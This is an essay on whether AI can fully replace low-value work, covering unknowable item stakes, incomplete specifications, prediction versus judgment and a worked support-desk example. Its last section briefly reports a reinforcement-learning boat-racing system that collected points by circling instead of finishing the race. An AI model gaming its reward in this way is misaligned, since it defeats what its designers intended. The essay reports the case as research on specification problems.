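# Can AI Fully Replace Low-Value Work When a Task's Value Is Hard to Define in Advance?

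## The argument and the terms it uses

Many firms plan to give their low-value work to artificial intelligence (AI) and keep their employees for the rest. Low-value work is a steady flow of items, such as routine support requests and minor bug reports, that are typically cheap to do and matter little. The plan assumes that a firm can tell which work is low-value and that software can do all of it. Critics argue that nobody can say in advance which items will matter little, or write down everything that a category of task involves. In their view, an automated system will therefore run into cases nobody foresaw and get some of them wrong, so people will have to supervise it. If the critics are right, a firm can reduce the hours its employees spend on such work, but not to zero.

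In May 2026, Bill Winters, the chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, told a briefing in Hong Kong that the bank was in some cases replacing "lower-value human capital" with technology. The Star's *StanChart CEO says AI to replace ‘lower-value human capital’* (2026) reports that the bank intends to cut more than 15% of its support staff by 2030, from about 52,000 at the end of 2025. Burleigh (2026), in *After receiving backlash, the CEO of Standard Chartered apologizes*, reports that Winters wrote that the bank was trying to move people from "lower-value" jobs into "higher-value" ones, and then, after an outcry, apologised for his choice of words. His original phrase describes the workers as low-value, but the plan only makes sense if the work is low-value, and the critics' objection also concerns the work.

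That objection has two older roots. One is the idea that a machine needs instructions, which the World Economic Forum's *These are the jobs robots can't do* (2019) states as "robots cannot do what humans cannot tell them to do". The other is cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in the early 1980s, when computers were taking control of safety-critical systems. According to Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), the field's main lesson is that automation changes people's work rather than reducing it, and creates some entirely new work, such as supervising the machine.

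### Tasks, jobs and streams

A task is a unit of work with an output, such as answering one support request. A job is a bundle of tasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks across the 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do, or about 18.5 per occupation. A stream is a continuing flow of items that a firm treats as one kind of task, such as all incoming bug reports. When economists write "task" they usually mean something closer to a stream, since an O*NET entry describes a kind of work rather than individual cases. Much of the argument depends on the difference between a task and a stream, because a stream can contain a nontrivial item even if it is trivial on average.

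Most economic analysis of automation starts from a model of tasks. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treated work as a series of tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, because both carry out steps that somebody has fixed beforehand for each contingency. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit rules, and "nonroutine" if people did not understand the rules well enough to code them. To explain why people often cannot state the rules they follow, they quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell".

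The model itself is short:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ, with β between 0 and 1

Output (Q) depends on routine labour (R), computer capital (C) and nonroutine labour (N). Routine labour and computer capital are added together, so one unit of computer capital can replace one unit of routine labour. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so a larger supply of routine work makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, people do less routine work, and demand for nonroutine work rises. American data for 1960 to 1998 fitted this pattern. Almost half of the effect that Autor and colleagues estimated on demand for college-educated workers came from changes in what people did within the same occupations.

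Acemoglu and Restrepo, in a 2019 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, add the creation of new tasks. They argue that automation always lowers labour's share of the value that firms produce, and can lower demand for labour even as productivity rises. New tasks in which people have the advantage have the opposite effect. In both accounts, technology takes over tasks, and what happens to a job depends on which tasks remain and whether new ones are added.

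The 2003 model includes an early version of the critics' point about specification, that a task cannot be automated without explicit rules. That point can become outdated. Autor and colleagues listed driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine tasks, but machines now do both because engineers trained systems on examples instead of writing out the rules. Autor and colleagues did describe the need for explicit instructions as a constraint that held "at present". They also warned against assuming that a machine must do everything the person did. Cash machines, for example, took over much of a bank teller's work without verifying signatures or making polite conversation.

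By late 2026, the systems that firms have in mind are mostly AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes a common measure of their ability, the 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need for software tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a figure of about twelve hours for a leading model in March, with a wide margin of error, and newer models have exceeded it. In November METR (2026), the research organisation behind the measure, called Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. By August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour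 that employees worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Models have more difficulty with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. The 50% time horizon is also of little use for judging a stream of tasks that nobody monitors, because the problem there is the occasional task that goes wrong.

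### The five premises

In numbered form the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably tell which items are low-value before doing the work.
2. Nobody can completely specify a category of task in advance.
3. An AI system will therefore meet cases that nobody provided for, and it will fail on some of them.
4. The system will not reliably recognise those cases itself.
5. The failures cost enough that people must oversee the stream.

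Conclusion: AI cannot fully replace low-value work.

When the critics say AI "cannot" fully replace this work, they mean that a firm would lose more than it saved if it stopped checking and let the system run, though any firm could do so.

Premise 1 concerns the stake of an item, which is what the firm loses if it handles that item wrongly. A firm may know from its records that the average bug report matters little without knowing the stake of the report that came in this morning. Finding out takes effort of the kind that economists of AI call judgment.

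In Premise 2, to specify a task is to state, before the work starts, what counts as doing it correctly in every case. A specification fails when it doesn't cover the exceptions, or edge cases. These are items that have the same label as the rest of a stream but need different handling from the usual item.

The "therefore" in premise 3 is not fully justified, because the fact that nobody provided for a case does not show that the system will fail on it. A new employee on a support desk also lacks a complete specification but copes with most of what comes in, and a system that has learned from examples may do the same. Variety alone does not make work hard. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports the economist Luis Garicano's point that a kiosk may replace shop greeters and front-desk receptionists even though every visitor wants something different, because little of what visitors want takes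 much thought. But premise 3 requires only that the system fail sometimes, and even a low failure rate will produce some failures when there are many cases.

Premise 4 is about handover, in which the system passes an item to a person because its confidence is low or the item looks unusual. If the premise is false and the system hands over every exception, people no longer need to check the ordinary items, which saves a lot of work, but they still have to handle the exceptions. The critics' conclusion would therefore still hold, although they would lose their reason for having people check every item.

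Premise 5 introduces oversight, meaning people who check the system's work, item by item or by sample, and have the power to correct it. Oversight carries a verification cost, which is the time and money needed to establish that an output is right. Wilmers and colleagues found that even a non-technical employee at Anthropic would need half the working week just to read everything their agents produce. A firm might reasonably decide that accepting the errors is cheaper. If an unattended system sends a customer the wrong pens, the firm can refund the customer, and it would make no sense to pay somebody to inspect every order of pens.

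Defenders of the business plan therefore have two main arguments for full replacement. The first is that learned systems will handle the exceptions correctly without a specification. The second is that the remaining errors in low-value work are minor enough to accept. Defenders who make the second argument accept almost everything the critics say about specification but still reject their conclusion.

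### Full replacement and two claims that resemble it

Full replacement means that a stream runs with no person handling or checking individual items. Engineers may still maintain the software, and a manager may still read the monthly total of complaints. But if someone checks even fifty finished items a week, the stream is not fully replaced.

In partial automation, AI does part of the work in a stream and people handle or check the rest. Li and colleagues treat no automation, partial automation and full automation as three options from which a firm picks the cheapest, and they conclude that partial automation often is. Getting a system to a good standard may be fairly cheap, but getting it from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more, and at some point the extra accuracy costs more than the labour it saves. They tested this on computer vision, so applying it to language models assumes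 that both kinds of system improve in similar ways with more data and computing power. The balance also shifts when many firms share one system and split the cost of building it. This argument differs from the critics' but reaches a similar conclusion, though a less absolute one because it depends on prices, which change.

People often confuse full replacement with the claim that most items need no person. That claim can be true of a stream of work in which full replacement fails, and the figures that companies publish tend to be relevant only to that claim. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses of its Claude models through its programming interface followed an automation pattern, in which the user delegates the task instead of working through it with the model. This figure measures how often users delegate tasks, and a person may still read all of the output.

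Fully replacing a stream of work is also different from eliminating the jobs of the people who do it. Most jobs include many tasks, so AI could take over one stream entirely and still leave those people with plenty to do. Jobs can also be lost when a stream is only partly automated. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that he had cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, as Burleigh reports, while people still handled about half of the company's interactions. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Their accounts may be biased because their employers are Anthropic's customers, but they are consistent with partial automation being common and still changing employment.

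Exceptions aside, some low-value work may stay with people because it matters too little to be worth automating. Fortune (2026) describes a later paper by Restrepo in which this happens in an economy where AI can do all the work that growth depends on. The remaining work pays poorly there, since a worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

### A support desk

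An example with made-up numbers illustrates the argument. A support desk gets 1,000 requests a week. Each request costs $5 if a person handles it and $0.20 if an AI system does. Of these requests, 980 are ordinary and 20 are exceptions, such as a password reset request that is really an attempt to steal an account. People handle every request correctly. The AI system handles the ordinary requests correctly but mishandles every exception it does not pass to a person, and each mistake costs the firm $500.

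On this desk, premise 1 means that nobody knows on Monday morning which 20 requests are dangerous. A thief's request carries the same label as an honest customer's, and resetting a password is very low-value work. Premise 2 is true if the manual, however long, cannot list every way a thief might pose as a customer. Under premise 3, the system resets the password for a thief whose method is missing from the manual. If premise 4 also holds, the system detects nothing odd in the request and keeps it. Whether premise 5 holds depends on how the $500 losses compare with the cost of having people look for them.

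Two of these assumptions favour the critics. Real support staff make mistakes, including on this kind of request, and a real AI system would get some of the exceptions right.

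## When the value of a task becomes known

"Low-value" work can mean at least four things: the work pays a low wage, each item has a low price, the stream of items contributes little on average, or the firm would lose little by getting one particular item wrong. Premise 1 uses the fourth meaning. Firms tend to plan from wages and averages because those are the figures they have.

The four senses give different figures for the support desk. Suppose staff earn $20 an hour and spend fifteen minutes on a request, so handling it costs $5. That wage depends on how many people can do the work, not on what a mistake would cost. The price of a password reset is zero, because the firm doesn't charge customers for it. Suppose also that a mistake on an ordinary request costs nothing, because the customer asks again. Then 980 requests have a stake of zero and 20 have a stake of $500. The median stake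 is zero, but the mean is $10 (20 × $500 ÷ 1,000), which is twice the cost of having a person handle the request, even though no single request has a stake of $10.

A manager who looks at a typical request will therefore see trivial work, even though the staff protect an average of $10,000 a week for $5,000 in wages. The usual definition of low-value work fits this desk, but nobody can use it to classify a single request. The definition also leaves out some benefits of easy work, such as practice for junior staff.

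### Why an average is a poor guide to one item

The value in a stream of work is skewed when a few items carry most of it. Ideas for improving software are a well-measured example. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe one such idea in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on online experiments. In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested lengthening each ad's headline by joining it to the line of text below. Bing's staff gave the idea a low priority, and it waited more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours an alert went off because revenue looked too high to be true. The change had raised Bing's revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

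Bing's staff learned this from an A/B test, which shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. But only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were supposed to improve, and the success rate for some measures at Bing and Google is 10% to 20%.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, measured the skew in 1,466 Bing experiments with an average of 19 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average change was 0.001% and the standard deviation 0.063%, but the best result was a gain of 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the average. People in the business value a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars. The curve that best fitted the data had tails so fat that its variance was infinite. With such a distribution, the average of past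 items settles very slowly because a single new item can still shift it.

Bing's engineers were in much the same position as a manager sorting a queue of support requests. They had guessed wrong so often that they had come to treat new ideas as roughly equal in promise. Ideas for a search engine differ from support requests, however, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a mature product like Bing. The importance of a security report may also be unclear until somebody investigates. *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets* (2025) describes a related problem with software that ranks support tickets by urgency. Highly critical tickets are rare, so the software's training data contain few of them.

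Azevedo and colleagues proposed sorting less as a remedy. They calculated that Bing would gain by testing more ideas on fewer users each, and could run 20% more experiments just by dropping the filter that rejected ideas beforehand. This helps the defenders of automation more than the critics, because if an item is cheap enough to do, nobody needs to know its value first. But the remedy depends on mistakes being reversible. Bing can switch off a bad headline after a week, but a firm may not be able to recover what a thief takes from an account.

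### Prediction and judgment

A person can know all the relevant facts about a case and still not know what to do, because they don't know what each outcome is worth. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds an economic model around the distinction between prediction and judgment. In its example, a bank has to approve or refuse a credit-card transaction that may be fraudulent. The bank would approve the transaction if it were certain it was legitimate and refuse it if it were certain of fraud. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by turning away an honest customer or paying a thief. Estimating the chance of fraud is prediction, and working out the losses is judgment. Prat (2019), in his *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, notes that economists nearly always assume the payoffs are known, which he calls highly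 unrealistic.

In the general model, a decision maker chooses between a safe action, which always yields S, and a risky action, which yields either R or r, where R > S > r. They don't know the state, meaning the situation they are in, or whether the risky action yields R or r in that state. Before they have thought about it, the probability that it yields R in any given state is v. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the risky action's expected payoff, vR + (1 − v)r, is no greater than S, so somebody who hasn't worked out the payoffs should choose the safe action.

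Under that assumption, prediction alone has no value, because a decision maker who learns the state but not the payoff will still take the safe action. If they also learn the payoff, they can take the risky action when it yields R and the safe action otherwise, for an average payoff of vR + (1 − v)S.

Judgment takes time, however. In each period of thinking, the decision maker works out the payoff with probability λ. The discount factor δ, which is less than 1, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. They may succeed in the first period, or fail and succeed in the second, and so on, so the share of the payoff that is left after the wait is, on average,

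λ̂ = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, λ̂ is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, so judgment reduces the payoff by about 9%.

Now suppose there are N possible states, and state i has probability μᵢ. An AI system can identify the first m of them. In the others it can tell only that the state is one of those it cannot identify, and the decision maker plays safe. The expected value is

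V = λ̂ Σ(i = 1 to m) μᵢ[vR + (1 − v)S] + Σ(i = m+1 to N) μᵢS

Suppose a bank must decide whether to approve an unusual card purchase (the numbers here are made up). The safe action is to hold the payment and text the customer a security code, which is worth $10 (S). The risky action is to approve the payment at once, which is worth $20 (R) if it turns out well and −$20 (r) if it doesn't. Knowing the state may not tell the bank which action is better. For example, it might know that the cardholder's son is using the card and still not know whether to approve the payment. If the chance that approving turns out well (v) is 0.3, approving without judgment is worth 0.3 × $20 − 0.7 × $20 = −$8. With judgment, the bank approves only when that is the better action and holds the payment otherwise, which is worth 0.3 × $20 + 0.7 × $10 = $13. The delay reduces this to $11.82.

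Suppose there are four states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the AI system can identify the first two, V is 0.7 × $11.82 + 0.3 × $10, or $11.27, compared with $10 if the bank always takes the safe action. If the system can also identify the third, V rises to $11.64. Better prediction also makes judgment more valuable. Instant judgment (λ̂ = 1) would add $0.83 when the system identifies two states and $1.06 when it identifies three.

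### Why firms judge late

The same model suggests one reason firms seldom know the value of each item in advance. Suppose there are only two states, equally likely. If the bank waits until it knows the state, it has one payoff to work out, and the decision is worth $11.82. If it has to settle its policy beforehand, approving at once makes sense only if that pays in both states, so the bank may have to work out two payoffs. Its best approach is to work out the payoff in one state and go on to the other only if the first is favourable. That is worth 0.91 × (0.3 × 0.91 × $13 + 0.7 × $10), or about $9.59. The bank would get $10 from playing safe without working out either payoff, so working them out in advance is not worth the effort. With hundreds of possible states, most of that effort would go on cases that never came up.

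This result rests on the strong assumption that the decision maker forgets the payoff after each decision. A real bank that meets the same state a thousand times will work out the payoff once and write a rule. Agrawal and colleagues allow for this in their analysis of automation, where they order the states from most to least common. In the most common states, 1 to k, somebody already knows the best action and engineers can program it. In the rarest, nobody knows anything better than the safe default, which a machine can apply as well as a person can. People are left with the states in between, which the system can identify but which are too rare for anyone to have written a rule.

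If k is 1 and m is 3, the bank's software handles the most common 40% of unusual purchases by rule and sends a security code in the rarest 10%, while people judge the other 50%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the most complex tasks may be more amenable to automation, not less, although many people would expect the strangest cases to go to staff. This works only if a tolerable default exists and the system can detect when it cannot identify a case. The model assumes the second condition, but premise 4 contradicts it. On the support desk, a system that mistakes a thief for a forgetful customer will apply the rule for forgetful customers instead of the default.

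The range of states that people handle also changes over time. As prediction improves, the system can identify more states, which at first creates more work for human judgment. But a machine can learn from each human decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected prediction to replace judgment at the margin in this way, but only within limits, because rare events supply too few examples, privacy keeps some data out of reach, and employees may sabotage training meant to replace them. The same paper shows that people with limited attention will leave some decisions to a machine even where they would decide better themselves.

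### Before, during or after the work

How far premise 1 holds depends on when the firm learns what is at stake in an item. Sometimes the firm knows beforehand because it has capped the stakes. If a support system can refund at most $50, a wrong refund costs at most $50. In other cases, the stakes emerge during the work. For example, a customer who wants a password reset may give an odd answer to a follow-up question, which nobody could have known about when sorting the queue that morning.

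A task's stakes may also become known only afterwards. Another paper by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), assumes that a decision maker learns an action's payoff in a state only by experiencing that state. Web design shows how little people can tell in advance. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from the testing company Squoosh, cites a contest in which more than 200 professionals tried to pick the winners of eight real A/B tests for prize money. They averaged 29%, no better than chance. Dooskin then asked 15 experts to pick winners, and they agreed with each other fairly well but also did no better than chance. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, did only slightly better than chance on 330 tests. This is probably because the experts and the model shared the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page.

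That was in June 2026. By November the company had UX-1, a model trained on records of people browsing. In *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga et al., 2026), UX-1 simulated 1,000 shoppers for each version of a page and predicted whether the old version would win, the new one would, or the test would be inconclusive. It was right on 84% of 318 past tests, compared with 61.6% for the best general-purpose model. Dooskin had warned that a model can score well on catalogues of A/B tests by always picking the new version, but the new version won only 137 of these tests, and no single answer given every time could have scored above 57%. UX-1 did miss 19 of those 137 winners. Still, the right data made it possible to largely predict a value that professionals could not guess beforehand, so whether premise 1 holds depends partly on the tools available at the time.

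### Whether only people can judge value

The 2019 assumption by Agrawal and colleagues that only people can work out payoffs now looks too strong. They reasoned that an AI system could not discover what people want, except through some simple experiments.

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. An agent that saw only a person's past choices matched 74% of that person's later choices, and an agent that saw only the written instructions matched 71%. An agent needed to see only two past choices to do as well as one that saw the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the full set of choices, which suggests that people knew what they preferred but had trouble putting it into words. As Polanyi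 remarked, we know more than we can tell, but a model can learn some of what we can't tell by observing what we do. Lotteries are a simple setting, though, because every prize and probability is shown.

Errands are harder for agents to get right. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents tasks on a simulated phone, with a record of 3,051 past events in the user's life. One request was to book "my usual restaurant" for the next day. The record shows which restaurant that is, but the agent must ask for the time and the number of guests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions, but it did everything the way the user wanted in only 47.7% of tasks. It got 76.3% of the details right when the record contained the answer and 51.3% when it had to ask. It asked for fewer than half of the details it needed from the user. Adding a step for clarifying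 questions helped, but the agents then asked more unnecessary questions.

Newer models will probably infer more from the same record and ask better questions, but they cannot infer a fact that no record contains. On the support desk, the stakes of a request often depend on such a fact, namely who is really asking.

A firm also needs to know whether finished work is any good, and how closely automated graders match people on this varies with how much of the standard people have already written down. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared finished pieces of professional work. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. On open-ended business cases, *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.54 between automated and human scores, close to the agreement among human graders,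 although the automated grader was more lenient. In *MKA* (2026), where graders worked from written criteria, the automated grader matched people on 96.2% of verdicts and people matched each other on 99.8%. Experts often disagree without such criteria, and much of the judgment evidently goes into writing them. Once they are written, a machine can apply them nearly as well as a person.

Research shows a similar split. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose which machine-learning experiments to run, which requires guessing the value of work before doing it. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, so the model was better at telling which experiments were worth running. But the tasks came with a score to maximise and quick feedback, so the payoffs were already settled. In Agrawal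 and colleagues' terms, this is closer to prediction than to judgment.

Somebody still has to decide what the score should be. Prat used the example of university admissions, where a system trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades, but the university doesn't know how admitting people with high grades will affect its reputation and finances decades later. He argued that analysing large amounts of data cannot answer that question. Few support desks face a question this large. Most firms know roughly what a stolen account costs them, and the information usually missing in low-value work is about the particular case.

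### Deciding from the distribution

A firm may not need to know which requests are dangerous to decide whether to automate a stream. It needs to know how many costly requests the stream contains and how much each one costs. People cost the support desk $5,000 a week. An AI system that handles every request itself costs $200 a week to run, plus the losses on 20 exceptions. If each exception costs $500, the losses come to $10,000, and full replacement costs more than it saves. If each costs $100, the losses come to $2,000, and full replacement saves $2,800 a week. The break-even point is a loss of $240 per exception.

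Insurers routinely work this way, and so did Azevedo and colleagues at Bing. They could not predict which idea would succeed, but they could estimate the distribution of gains from past experiments. In a follow-up article, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) set out a rule for using this distribution. A firm combines it with an idea's test result and adopts the idea if its expected value exceeds the cost of implementing it. For the decision to automate, this reply is the most damaging to premise 1, because it shows that even if the premise is true, a firm can often decide without the missing knowledge.

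The reply is weakest where the distribution has a fat tail. Suppose one support request in 20,000 leads to a loss of $1 million, perhaps because the account belongs to somebody with access to the firm's systems. That adds $50 to the average stake, ten times the cost of having a person handle the request. But a desk that handles 1,000 requests a week will get such a case only about once in 20 weeks. There is about a 67% chance that an eight-week trial will include none, and the firm would then believe the average stake was $10. Azevedo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem even with well over a thousand experiments, because a rough estimate of the tail relied on the 30 largest results and was sensitive to outliers.

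The distribution can also shift. Prat points out that a bank's fraud data come from people who are trying to get past the bank, and that they will change their behaviour once a new detection system is in place. Similarly, if thieves learn that the support desk's software now resets passwords without a person looking, there may soon be more than 20 of them a week, and records from the years when people answered the requests will understate the danger. A firm can limit both problems by capping what the system can do, for example by not letting it reset passwords on accounts with special access. Those requests then go to a person instead.

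Premise 1 is too broad as the critics state it. A person or a system can tell in advance that an item matters little if the firm has capped the amount at stake or good records show it. The premise holds where stakes vary widely and the fact that determines them appears only during or after the work. Even there, it counts against full replacement only if the expected losses exceed the savings, or if the costliest cases are too rare for the firm to estimate those losses with any confidence.

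## Why a category of task cannot be fully specified, and whether that matters

Premise 2, that nobody can completely specify a category of task in advance, is true of almost all office work. Philosophers, lawyers and economists explain this differently, and the differences matter for automation. A firm can close some gaps in its instructions by writing a longer manual, but others would remain however long the manual became.

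### Four reasons why instructions have gaps

People often do things well without being able to say how. Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how we do it. The economist David Autor named this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper. He argued that it had kept computers out of work that calls for flexibility and common sense, from cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph. An experienced support employee may sense from a polite question about old invoices that a customer is about to leave, but be unable to tell a new colleague which words suggested it.

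Even when people can state a rule, its words may not settle every case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this the "open texture" of concepts in a 1945 paper. He asked whether we would call an animal a cat if it looked like one but then grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. The meaning of the word "cat" doesn't decide the question, because nobody had such an animal in mind when they learned the word. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which a more precise rule can remove. However precise the rule, a case may always turn up that nobody foresaw when writing it.

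The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly bans cars, but it leaves open whether bicycles, roller skates or toy cars are banned too. Hart thought such gaps unavoidable because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied by asking whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a wartime truck in the park as a memorial. A truck is certainly a vehicle, so the difficulty in this case comes from the rule's purpose rather than the meaning of "vehicle".

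A software firm that tells its staff to close duplicate bug reports will run into both difficulties. Staff must decide whether the same crash on a different phone counts as a duplicate. They may also get a report that is clearly a duplicate but should stay open because it is the only one that explains how to reproduce the bug.

Economists who study contracts put more weight on the limits of foresight and the effort of drafting. Their ideal is the complete contingent contract, which specifies what each side must do and what it receives in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons why people hardly ever manage to write one. The parties cannot think of every circumstance, working out a term for each one may not be worth the effort, and no court could verify some of the facts that matter. Even a contract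 to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, since neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Support manuals have gaps for the same reasons. Suppose one kind of request arrives once every five years and costs the firm $30 if staff mishandle it. Paying someone $20 an hour to spend two hours writing instructions for it would waste money.

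The last reason is that people may not know what they want until they see a draft. The computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in 1986 that clients cannot fully specify a software product before they have tried some versions of it. A manager who asks for a one-page summary of customer complaints may realise only on reading it that they wanted the complaints grouped by product rather than region. Agrawal and colleagues start from a similar observation when they say that judgment is needed where nobody can describe the objective in advance.

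Whole organisations can be unable to specify a task fully, as Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture (1978) illustrates. In the 1930s Simon, an economist who studied how organisations make decisions, looked at the public playgrounds of Milwaukee. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly and appeared to agree about their aims, but kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have compared what an extra dollar achieved in each use, but nobody could measure this, and the two managers had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children played with adult guidance. Neither could have written a full specification of a well-run playground that the other would have accepted.

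Spending more on the manual reduces the gaps caused by cost and limited foresight, but it does little to capture tacit skill and cannot record a preference that nobody has formed yet. A firm can also change the task to suit the rules. Autor pointed out that engineers often simplify a machine's surroundings when they cannot make the machine more flexible, for example by laying out a warehouse for robots. An online form that offers customers six reasons for a refund simplifies office work in the same way, although some customers will have a reason that is not listed.

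### Working to rule

Work-to-rule protests suggest that even simple jobs have these gaps. In such a protest, employees do exactly what the written rules require and nothing else, and the work slows down or stops. The political scientist James C. Scott describes how Paris taxi drivers pressed their demands by obeying every article of the traffic code, which brought the city's traffic to a standstill. At the heavy machinery maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the engineers' procedures and stopped using the quicker ones they had devised themselves, which slowed production and lowered quality.

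A support desk would have the same trouble if its staff asked every customer every question in the script. Much of the job is knowing which questions to skip, though people don't normally notice this.

The protests are weaker evidence about what machines can do. New taxi drivers learn the unwritten practice by watching others and making mistakes, so learning it doesn't require a manual. Some of the delay also comes from too many rules, because organisations write some of them mainly to protect themselves if something goes wrong.

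### Hiring someone before the work is known

Employers have always delegated work that they could not fully specify. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, an early economic model of employment, Simon (1951) treated this as the reason for hiring someone. A sales contract sets a particular task and a price, whereas an employment contract sets a wage and a range of tasks from which the employer chooses later. Simon called this power to choose "authority", which he said exists because the worker accepts it.

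If x is the task and w is the wage, the two sides' satisfaction is

Employer: F₁(x) − a₁w

Worker: F₂(x) + a₂w

F₁(x) is the value of task x to the employer. F₂(x) is how the worker feels about doing it, and is negative if they would prefer not to. The constants a₁ and a₂ convert money into satisfaction. When the two sides make their agreement, they know only how likely different values of F₁ and F₂ are. The employer finds out the actual values later, before choosing x.

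Suppose an office wants an assistant for Thursday afternoon (the numbers are made up, and a₁ and a₂ are both 1). By then either typing minutes or answering complaints will be urgent, with equal probability. The urgent task will be worth $200 to the office and the other $80. The assistant would need at least $60 to type the minutes and $70 to answer the complaints. If the two sides agree on a task on Monday, either task has an expected value of 0.5 × $200 + 0.5 × $80 = $140, so they should choose the minutes, which require less pay. That leaves a gain of $80 to share. If the office can wait until Thursday to choose, it always gets the $200 task. The assistant then needs $65 on average, and the shared gain rises to $135.

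The assistant still has a reason to limit the range of tasks. Suppose the office could also have them clear out the cellar. This is worth $210 to the office, but the assistant would not do it for less than $250. With the wage already fixed, the office would choose the cellar because $210 is more than $200, and the two sides together would lose $40. They do better to leave the cellar out of the contract. Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe Simon's argument as a trade-off between flexibility and the risk that the employer misuses the power to choose tasks. Raith (2023) generalises Simon's theory and compares employment with the alternative of striking a new bargain whenever a task comes up.

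In his Nobel lecture, Simon reduced the model to two conditions, using a secretary as his example. The employer does not know in advance which letters will need typing, and the secretary does not much mind which ones they are. AI meets both conditions at least as well as a secretary does. A firm can pay for access to a language model without deciding in advance what to use it for, and it costs no more to use on tedious letters than on interesting ones.

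But the model covers only part of the critics' problem. It lets the employer postpone choosing between tasks, and it assumes that the worker can do whichever one the employer picks. An instruction to type a letter does not specify what the secretary should do if the customer's name is misspelled in the letter.

The law helps with gaps of this kind. Baudry and Tinel (2004), in *Authority inside the firm*, draw on a study by the economist Scott Masten of how courts treat employees and independent contractors. Employees have an implied duty to obey reasonable orders and to act in the employer's interest, and a court can make a disloyal employee pay damages. The employer may direct how employees work as well as what they produce. When something unforeseen happens, the employer can in effect complete the contract by deciding what the employee should do. The power to decide what a contract leaves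 open is called a residual control right, and in one influential economic theory it belongs to whoever owns the equipment.

Premise 2 is therefore not enough to show that AI can't take over a stream of work, because the same argument would rule out hiring people. The critics must also claim that people, unlike machines, can fill gaps in their instructions. They can fairly add that most employees have somebody to ask. In Simon's model the employer is still there when the work comes up, whereas under full replacement nobody at the firm deals with the individual item.

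### What fills the gaps for people

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how people might differ from machines here. They compare contracts with reward functions, which are formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. An ideal reward function, like a complete contract, would cover every situation, giving the right score to each possible action. In practice, designers fail to think of some situations, decide that others are not worth the effort, and do not know how to turn some of their aims into a score. For example, OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to collect points by going round in circles and never finished the race.

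On this view, faulty rewards are common and largely unavoidable, even with better engineering. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models and adds that designers would still find it hard to translate human values into a reward even if they could cover every situation.

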